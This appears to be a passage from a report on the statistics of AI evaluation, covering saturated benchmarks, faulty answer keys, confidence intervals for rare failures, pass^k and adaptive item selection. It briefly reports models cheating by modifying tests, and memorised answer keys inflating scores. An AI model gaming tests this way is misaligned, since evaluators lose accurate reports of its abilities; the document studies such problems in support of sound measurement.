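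METR has since relied less on the old suite. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (summarised in METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to judge. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

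The November update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Because every model failed, the task is at its floor, and a simple count of useful designs can't separate the models any more than it could at the ceiling.

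Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and experienced programmers might have to leave their jobs to take part.

### Faulty scenarios fail on every run

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, shows how faulty questions can limit a benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Lee puts the practical maximum at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. He adds that differences between scores in the 88% to 93% range could be random noise.

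GPT-4o scores 88.7% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scores 90.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this gap is about four standard errors wide, too large for sampling noise alone to explain. The gap is still hard to interpret because it's much smaller than the share of questions that may be wrong.

OpenAI found a much higher rate of faults in the part of SWE-bench Verified that it examined. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports on 138 of the 500 software tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the code, and others checked for behaviour the task description didn't mention. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

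The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that looked suspicious. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, not counting any faults in the 362 unaudited tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research organisation Epoch AI publishes its own results for the benchmark, rates it "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimated error rate of 5–10%. The estimates may differ partly because they define errors differently. A test that rejects one correct solution may accept another, so a flawed task isn't always impossible to pass.

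These faults remained even though 93 software developers had helped check the tasks beforehand, with three people reviewing each one. Some faults are easier to notice once a capable model has produced a correct solution that the tests reject, because the reviewer can then compare that solution with the tests.

Harder benchmarks have had similar problems. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor, to be faulty. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the highest honest score would be about 70%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of research-level maths problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. In a tier of that size, one wrong answer key can change a score by 2.3 percentage points.

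Suppose 3% of the answer keys on a 1,000-question benchmark are wrong. A model's expected score is

Score = (1 − f) × q + f × m

where f is the share of wrong keys, q is the model's success probability on sound questions, and m is the probability that its answer matches a wrong key. Here f is 0.03, and a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%.

Model E has a 99% chance of answering each sound question correctly, and model F has a 98% chance. If neither ever matches a wrong key, E scores 96.03% and F scores 95.06%. The wrong keys lower both scores but shrink the gap only from 1.00 to 0.97 points, because both models are marked wrong on the same 30 questions.

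If F saw the answers in its training data, memorised 15 of the 30 wrong keys and reproduces them every time, its score rises to 96.56% and it overtakes E. Ten memorised keys would have been enough to do this. With one run of each question, F's lead is about one standard error, so a careful evaluator would call the result a tie. With 50 runs, the lead is about seven standard errors, and the same evaluator would confidently conclude that F is the better model, when it is actually worse.

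A few runs can still help to find the wrong keys. In one pass, E fails about 40 questions, of which 30 have wrong keys and 10 are ordinary slips. If the evaluator reruns those 40, E will pass nearly all of the 10 and fail the 30 again. Somebody then has to read only about 30 questions instead of 1,000. The other 48 runs would add almost nothing. With F, the same procedure would find only 15 of the wrong keys, because F passes the questions whose wrong keys it has memorised.

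### Prompts, judges and computers

Even if every scenario is sound, the rest of the test can favour one model in the same way on every run. If the set-up shifts a model's score by a fixed amount c, the expected squared error of the score becomes

c² + (b + w/R)/N

Neither more runs nor more scenarios can reduce c². Suppose a model passes each of 100 scenarios 96% of the time, so that b is zero, and the set-up lowers its score by one percentage point. The typical error is then 2.2 points with one run per scenario and 1.04 points with fifty. Further runs bring the error closer to 1 point but never below it.

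With enough runs, a small shift like this will look like a real difference between models. Suppose two equally good models solve 98% of all scenarios, and an automatic grader rejects 0.5% of one model's correct answers because of their formatting. The chance of a statistically significant result is about 6% with 100 independent runs of each model, 38% with 5,000 and 91% with 20,000.

The software around an agent, called a scaffold, can have a much larger effect. Devstral-2's scores differed by 29 points between two scaffolds. A scaffold includes both instructions and tools, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of prompt wording, but it does show that a leaderboard partly compares scaffolds if each developer can choose their own.

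Epoch AI's prompt tells the model not to modify the tests. Epoch AI explains that without this instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match, and its solution would then fail the original tests. This failure would recur whenever the model made the same choice. METR likewise believes that the prompts in its software influence how often models cheat.

Changing the prompt may move scores by fewer points near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues cite parallel work by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who found that results become much less brittle on saturated benchmarks. The shape of the score scale would produce some of this by itself. A prompt that helps a model by 0.3 logits raises its score by 7.4 points from 50%, but by only 0.5 points from 98%. That is still half the gap between models A and B. A real difference in ability shrinks near the ceiling just as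 much as a prompt effect does, so the prompt remains as serious a rival explanation for a gap between models as it is at lower scores.

An evaluator can average out part of this error by writing several equivalent prompts and varying the prompt across runs. Fifty runs spread over ten prompts also show how much the score varies between prompts, which fifty runs with one prompt can't show.

The choice of judge creates a similar problem when an AI model does the grading. Even the three best judges in Zhang and Martinez's study disagreed with the human labels on about 5% of answers, which is five times the difference between a model that scores 98% and one that scores 99%. These errors do no harm if the judge makes the same ones for both models, but a judge biased toward one model's style will favour that model each time.

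Computing set-ups also affect which tasks count towards a score. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its servers. Some need network access, for instance, and others depend on incompatible software versions. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model failed all 16 and passed every other task. The real effect was probably far smaller, since at least one run on another version of the benchmark had solved 11 of the 16. Excluding them would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

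The 3.2-point limit matters most for the best models. A model that fails half of all tasks will probably fail about half of the excluded ones too, so leaving them out hardly changes its score. For a model that passes nearly everything else, tasks that fail because of the server could make up most of its failures.

Time limits can have the same effect. Mustahsan and colleagues set a limit of 120 seconds. Borderline cases vary from run to run, but a model that always needs 130 seconds will fail all 50 runs.

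### Why the scores level off

The survey and the audits examine benchmarks that models have already saturated, so it is hard to tell from them what caused the saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores gradually converge as developers repeatedly try to improve on a fixed test. But older tests also tend to be easier, and models may simply have learned to do the tasks in them. The survey can't separate these explanations because it compares different benchmarks at one moment, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the mechanism.

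The link between saturation and documented faults is ambiguous too. The 40 benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9, so researchers have had longer to find their faults. Researchers may also audit a benchmark because its scores have stopped rising, in which case saturation leads to the discovery of the faults.

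AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, as Lee notes, presumably because the scores stopped improving. The top five models on a published leaderboard may then all be old, and readers can't tell from the list whether the benchmark would separate newer ones.

An audit can establish that an answer key is wrong, which is stronger evidence than a correlation across benchmarks, but it doesn't show that wrong keys made the leading models tie. In the example with models E and F, 30 wrong keys lowered the maximum score by three points and hardly changed the gap until F memorised some of them. An audit that covers only failed tasks will also miss tasks that models pass because the tests are too lenient or the models have seen the answers. Reading a random sample of both passes and failures would give a better estimate of how many tasks are flawed.

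Changing the test itself can provide clearer evidence if evaluators change one thing at a time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits all at once, and key models scored significantly higher when it retested them. Something in the old set-up had held the models back, but the results don't show which part.

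## What repeated runs show about rare failures

A high-scoring benchmark is mainly a problem for ranking models, and replicates are much more useful when an evaluator wants to know how often one model fails. A company that lets an agent issue refunds, for example, needs to know whether it will pay the wrong customer once in 100 refunds or once in 10,000, and may not care whether a rival agent is slightly more capable. Running 100 scenarios once each could easily show no failures at either rate, but 5,000 runs would show about 50 failures at the higher rate and perhaps one at the lower. The test doesn't need to be hard for this purpose, because the failures that matter may be slips on easy tasks.

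### A perfect score has a standard error of zero

The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when the observed pass rate p is 100%. A model that passes 20 of 20 scenarios therefore gets a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, and 20 results can't justify that certainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals are wrong. The usual interval needs a large sample because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how the average of many independent results approaches a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 questions and models' true pass rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the usual 95% interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time.

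The error is much larger than that average near the ceiling. A model with a true pass rate of 99% gets a perfect score on 100 questions 37% of the time, and the interval then misses the true value. For this model, the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 63% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, fails in the same way, because resampling 100 passes always gives 100 passes. Resampling whole scenarios along with their runs doesn't help either.

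Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian method first treats every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. This gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Another method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

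| Method | 20 passes in 20 | 100 passes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100–100% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 83.9–100% | 96.3–100% |
| Bayesian | 83.9–99.9% | 96.4–99.97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2–100% | 96.4–100% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice. But overconfidence does more harm than caution in a claim about safety, so the method's coverage guarantee is arguably worth the extra width, which is less than one point here.

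All these methods assume independent results, but repeated runs of one scenario form a group. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own pass rate produced accurate intervals at every sample size. But a perfect record contains almost no information about how failures cluster, so the model's interval depends heavily on the evaluator's prior assumptions about clustering.

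### The rule of three

Evaluators can work out the upper limit on a failure rate by hand. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

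By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. The bound is one-sided, so it is slightly tighter than the two-sided intervals in the table.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, provides a check on the rule of three. Its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 independent components, which gives an exact upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, compared with 15% from the rule. When the results were split into 54 combinations of component and test regime, the exact bound was 5.4%, compared with 5.6%. The paper bases its safety verdict on the 20 components and treats the count of 54 as descriptive.

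One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. An evaluator who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs 300 runs with no failures, about 475 with one, or about 630 with two.

As failures get rarer, the number of runs needed to detect them soon becomes impractical. If a model gives a harmful response once in 100,000 runs, a test with 1,000 runs will find no harmful responses 99% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero harm can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. But the harm rate depends on what the judge counts as harm, so a stricter judge that also flags borderline responses can raise the rate enough to be detected in a practical number of runs.

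### Thirty scenarios, ten runs each

If an evaluator runs 30 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures, the rule of three puts the model's average failure rate on those scenarios below about 1%, because all 300 runs count towards that average. The bound holds even if some scenarios are riskier than others. The rule assumes that risk is equal across scenarios, which is when a given average failure rate is most likely to produce no failures.

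Suppose the model would fail every time on some share s of all possible scenarios. The evaluator misses this problem only if none of the 30 scenarios is of that kind, which has a probability of (1 − s)³⁰. This probability is 5% when s is 9.5%, close to 3/30. Running each scenario ten times doesn't change the result, because one run is enough to expose a scenario that the model always fails.

Extra runs do help with scenarios that the model fails only some of the time. The next table shows the largest share of the population that such scenarios could make up, at the 95% level, if the evaluator has seen no failures. It assumes that the model never fails the others.

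| Failure rate on the risky scenarios | 30 scenarios, 1 run | 30 scenarios, 10 runs | 30 scenarios, 50 runs | 300 scenarios, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 19% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| 1% | no limit | 99% | 24% | 99% |

If the model fails on one in ten runs of each risky scenario, running every scenario ten times lowers the bound from a useless 95% to 15%. That is a large gain for an evaluator who can't write more scenarios. But with 30 scenarios, no number of runs can bring the bound below 9.5%. Running 300 scenarios once takes as many runs as running 30 ten times, and gives a bound at least as low in every row.

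We can't use the ICC to tell which row applies when there are no failures, because the estimated between-scenario and within-scenario variances are both zero and the ICC is zero divided by zero. A perfect record is compatible with both rows. The 1% bound would also hold for the whole population if the risk of failure were the same on every scenario, but the population's failure rate could be as high as 9.5% if every scenario either always passed or always failed.

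Data from safety tests suggest that failures cluster on certain prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each model's response to each prompt three times. All three responses were safe in 81.7% of the prompt-model combinations, while several prompts produced three failures out of three. The least safe model failed on about 31.9% of its responses. If its failures had been spread evenly across prompts, about 32% of prompts would have had no failures in three samples, but about two thirds had none. Three safe responses are also weak evidence that an individual prompt is safe, since the upper bound on its failure rate is still 63%.

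Readers need to know what a developer counted before applying the rule of three to a published result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited one zero or near-zero result from each developer. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In the Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials. A reported 0% with no denominator is even less useful, because it may be 1 in 300, rounded down.

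### Passing every time

A customer who relies on an agent every day needs it to succeed every time, and the average pass rate doesn't show whether it will. A measure called pass^k is the probability that a model passes a scenario on all of k runs, averaged over the scenarios. Bjarnason and colleagues, who credit it to Yao and colleagues, estimate each scenario's contribution as

C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where m is the number of runs, c is the number of passes, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c passes. A task with eight passes in ten runs contributes 56/252, or 22%, to pass^5. Simply raising the observed pass rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%. That shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky pass rate raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

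In repeated runs of software tasks, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single run but only 15.5% on all five (pass^5). The figures for Devstral-2 were 63.5% and 49.1%. If each agent had been equally likely to solve every task, pass^5 would have been far lower, at 0.5% for DeepSWE-preview and 10% for Devstral-2. Both agents must therefore solve some of the tasks fairly reliably.

ThinkingBox-Bench is a set of 507 business tasks. In one task, a simulated customer asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent passes only if the request ends up in the booking records and the support ticket is closed correctly. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records. According to Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran each task 20 times and passed 65.36% of runs, but it passed all 20 on only 128 tasks (25.25%). It passed at least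 once on 91.12% of the tasks and failed every run on the other 45.

*One Success Isn't Reliability*, the accompanying paper by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), gives the same single-run score for GPT-5.4 and adds newer models. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of single runs, which Li and colleagues call compatible with GPT-5.4's score given the error bars. But Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 47.53% of the tasks, 22 percentage points more than GPT-5.4. If the two results are independent, that gap is more than seven standard errors, so it would very probably appear on new tasks of the same kind. However, the comparison combines figures from Microsoft's page and the paper, and the set-up may have changed between them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 37.91% on the page and 32.09% in the paper.

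Repeated runs showed that GPT-5.4's results on the same task varied more than Opus 5's, a difference that one run per task would have hidden. The published standard errors imply a within-task variance of about 0.10 for GPT-5.4 and 0.04 for Opus 5. Two runs per task would have been enough to find this difference instead of 20, since GPT-5.4 would be expected to pass one and fail the other on about 98 of the 507 tasks, and Opus 5 on about 40.

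A task can pass 20 times in a row and still have a real chance of failing. For any one task, 20 clean runs leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, and a task with a true pass rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing all 20. GPT-5.4's 128 tasks may well include some that passed every run by luck.

Near the ceiling, pass^k can make a small difference between models look large. A model that passes each scenario 99% of the time has a pass^20 of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 99.9%, pass^20 is about 98%. The gap grows from 0.9 to 16 percentage points, which gives a better idea of a customer's experience over 20 requests in a row but adds no evidence that the models differ.

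Suppose each of these models makes 2,000 runs. The gap of 0.9 points in their average pass rates has a standard error of 0.23 points. If the evaluator instead divides each model's runs into 100 blocks of 20 and compares the percentage of blocks without a failure, the gap is 16 points and its standard error is 4.1. Both numbers are about 18 times as large, so the gap is still about four standard errors wide. Distinguishing two high pass rates therefore takes about as many runs with blocks as without them.

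The ThinkingBox result was different because it depended on how each model's failures were distributed across tasks. Sets A and B, the two invented benchmarks, have the same average score of 96% and differ only in this distribution. The model that always passes 96 scenarios and always fails four has a pass^20 of 96%, while the model that passes every scenario 96% of the time has a pass^20 of 44%. An evaluator can't distinguish them by their average but can by their scenario-level results, with or without converting those to pass^k.

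Pass^20 also magnifies faults in the test. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct runs at random, a perfect model's average score falls to 99%, but its pass^20 falls to 82%. In ThinkingBox, a second language model plays the customer, so some of the variation between runs may come from the customer's replies.

### Ten runs of one network

Some scenarios are so expensive to build and run that an evaluator has only one or two of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 in 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model.

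The newer checkpoint completed six of its ten runs and the older one three, which is only weak evidence of an improvement. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would split nine completions at least this unevenly between two sets of ten runs about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The Wilson intervals for the completion rates also overlap widely, from 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the newer one.

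Bowyer and colleagues find Fisher's test too conservative in small samples. Their Bayesian method, which starts by treating all completion rates as equally likely, gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better on this network, which is far from proof. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, the evaluator would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a significant result. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens per run.

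Chance could also explain why the count for GPT-5.5 changed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports 2 completions in 10 from the institute's earlier tests, while the institute's later post gives 3 in 10. If a model's true completion rate were 25%, two separate sets of ten runs would produce different counts about four times in five.

A single completion shows that a model can finish this simulation, but an absence of completions is much weaker evidence that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, yet its true completion rate could still be as high as 26%. The difference between its 0 in 10 and Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 has a p-value of 0.21. Counting completed steps gives more information per run than counting completions. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

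Repeated runs on one network let the evaluator estimate the completion rate for that network as precisely as the budget allows, but not how much the rate varies between networks. The newer checkpoint also completed the institute's second network, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the first success wasn't unique to one design. The institute doesn't use its two networks to estimate time horizons. It also cautions that the completion rates may not carry over to many real systems, which have active defenders that the two networks lack.

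The institute's narrower cyber tests have the same limit at the ceiling. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts at least eight hours on every run. With only six tasks, the upper bound on the share of similar tasks that it would always fail is 39%, and repeating the same six can't reduce that bound.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A model in public use may receive billions of requests, and estimating risk at that scale with the rule of three would take far too many test runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the risk from a much smaller test. The method relies on each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a bad response. A prompt that has never produced one may still have a small chance of doing so. In a large set of prompts, most of the risk often comes from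 the few with the highest probabilities.

The researchers first measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test. They convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest:

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts with at least that score, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept. Extending the line to a larger n predicts the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among n. The line is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

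Along the line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a p of 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and applying it once more gives 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

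Jones and colleagues tested this by asking Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

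Most of these tests calculated the chance of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities. This takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

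Replicates are essential to this version of the method, since a single response can't show that a prompt fails 2% of the time. But sampling 1,000 prompts 100 times each takes 100,000 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten worst, which would leave more runs for the others. The method also needs many different prompts to estimate how quickly the risk rises towards the worst of them. It wouldn't work for the example with 30 scenarios and no failures, because every observed elicitation probability would be zero, and the score of a zero is minus infinity.

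The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model would break this assumption, and a forecast based on past prompts could then be far too low. The researchers checked the forecasts only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of requests extrapolates beyond what they checked. The line also depends on ten prompts, so a different sample of prompts can change it considerably.

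## Experiments that change the test

When two models tie near the top of a benchmark, an evaluator can change the scenarios or the scoring instead of adding runs. ARC Prize's tests offer a natural experiment, because many models have scores on more than one version. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

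### Harder scenarios

ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten model releases, dated from June to November 2026, that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. This spread is weak evidence of real differences between the models, because ten equally good models with independent results would typically spread over about seven points by chance if the hidden test has 120 tasks, as the public one does.

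Seven of the ten also have ARC-AGI-3 scores. Six of them scored between 96.4% and 100%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%. The harder test therefore showed one large difference that ARC-AGI-1 did not, but the other six were still close together, now near the harder test's ceiling.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
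| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tie on ARC-AGI-1. Sol leads by 2.1 points on ARC-AGI-2, well within the noise, and Opus 5 leads by 22.4 points on ARC-AGI-3. The hidden version of ARC-AGI-3 has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. If each game is scored between 0% and 100%, the 22.4-point gap is at least three standard errors. The 55 games therefore separated two models that might have stayed tied on ARC-AGI-1 no matter how many runs were added. Opus 5 was also at a slight disadvantage on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was only time to test it at the "High"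 setting of reasoning effort, at which it scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 instead of 90.4%.

A harder test can also be too hard. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. At that point the new test was no better at ranking leading models than a saturated one. It still can't separate weaker models. Mercury 3 Preview and Muse Spark Open are 4.3 points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but only a quarter of a point apart on ARC-AGI-3.

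Eight months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 100%. The five highest scores now span 2.5 points, while the same five models span 4.5 points on ARC-AGI-2. Within a year, the replacement benchmark had lost most of its ability to distinguish between the leading models.

### The same games with different software

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly partly because the software around the models changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations.

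ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The same games could therefore distinguish the six levels with the Standard harness but barely did so with the Provider Adapter. Saturation depends on the whole set-up, and an evaluator who makes the set-up more generous can push scores closer to the ceiling without changing any scenario.

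The harness also complicates the comparison between Sol and Opus 5. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which Sol kept its reasoning and summarised older context. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores so that every model faces the same conditions.

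Using a common harness makes the comparison fair in one sense, but some models may depend more than others on what it removes. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 would probably also gain from its own developer's software. The same article reports that Opus 5 was only statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. The 22-point lead on ARC-AGI-3 holds for those games and that harness, but it is weaker evidence of a general advantage in learning unfamiliar games.

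### Choosing the most informative items

An evaluator may not need new scenarios if some in the old benchmark still separate the models. Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al.) uses item response theory to look for them. In this theory, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of success on the item and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

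Hofmann and colleagues first used existing results from 102 models on a public leaderboard to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item on six benchmarks. Each test of a new model begins with the same item. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability from all its answers so far, then picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability. It stops after a set number of items and reports the estimated ability instead of the percentage correct.

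The most informative item can be easier or harder than the one that best matches the model's ability, because information also depends on discrimination. For a model with an estimated ability of 2, an item with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1 provides information of 0.25. An item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2 provides 0.42, so the software picks this easier item. If the model passes, its estimated ability rises and the next item will usually be harder.

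The researchers tested the method on six models, at 61 to 94 checkpoints during each model's training. They compared it with the percentage correct on a random sample of items.

| Measure | Random, 10 items | Fluid, 10 items | Random, 500 items | Fluid, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting ranks on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between training checkpoints (lower is better) | 29.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
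| Correlation between score and training progress (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Estimating ability reduced the fluctuation only when the items were chosen to be informative. With 500 random items, the fluctuation in estimated ability was 10.9, slightly worse than the 10.2 for the plain percentage. With informative items, it fell to 4.9. Estimating ability did help to predict ranks on a related benchmark, even with random items.

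The software can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, that took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway. A fixed number of items would have been wasteful early on or too imprecise midway.

Fluid Benchmarking also mostly avoided mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a random selection of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive selection. These counts probably miss many errors, because about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain one and a random hundred should therefore include six or seven, but the ratio is still encouraging. Strong models often do no better than weak ones on a mislabelled question, so its discrimination is low and the software rarely picks it.

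That protection may fail for the best models. If none of the earlier models solved an item, its fitted difficulty is the maximum, and the method can't distinguish a very hard item from an extremely hard one. Hofmann and colleagues warn that a new model stronger than all 102 would quickly reach those items. Questions with wrong answer keys are likely to be among them, since capable models fail those too. The researchers recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with results from newer models.

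Selecting items also can't add information that the benchmark lacks. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and the hardest is four units below a model's ability, the most informative item has an information value of 0.018, a fourteenth that of a well-matched item. The experiments used models still in training, before the stages that turn them into assistants, so they are only indirect evidence about two finished models that score 98% and 99%. The method would be most useful for those two if the benchmark contains a few contested scenarios among many easy ones.

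### Signal, noise and a finer metric

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) ask in *Signal and Noise* which benchmarks help developers choose between ways of training a model. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by their average. When a benchmark has a high ratio of signal to noise, the differences between models' scores are large compared with how much each model's score varies between checkpoints.

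To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio is useful, they took an existing collection of models of several sizes, trained on 25 different datasets. They measured decision accuracy, which is how often the small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters did. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it across benchmarks.

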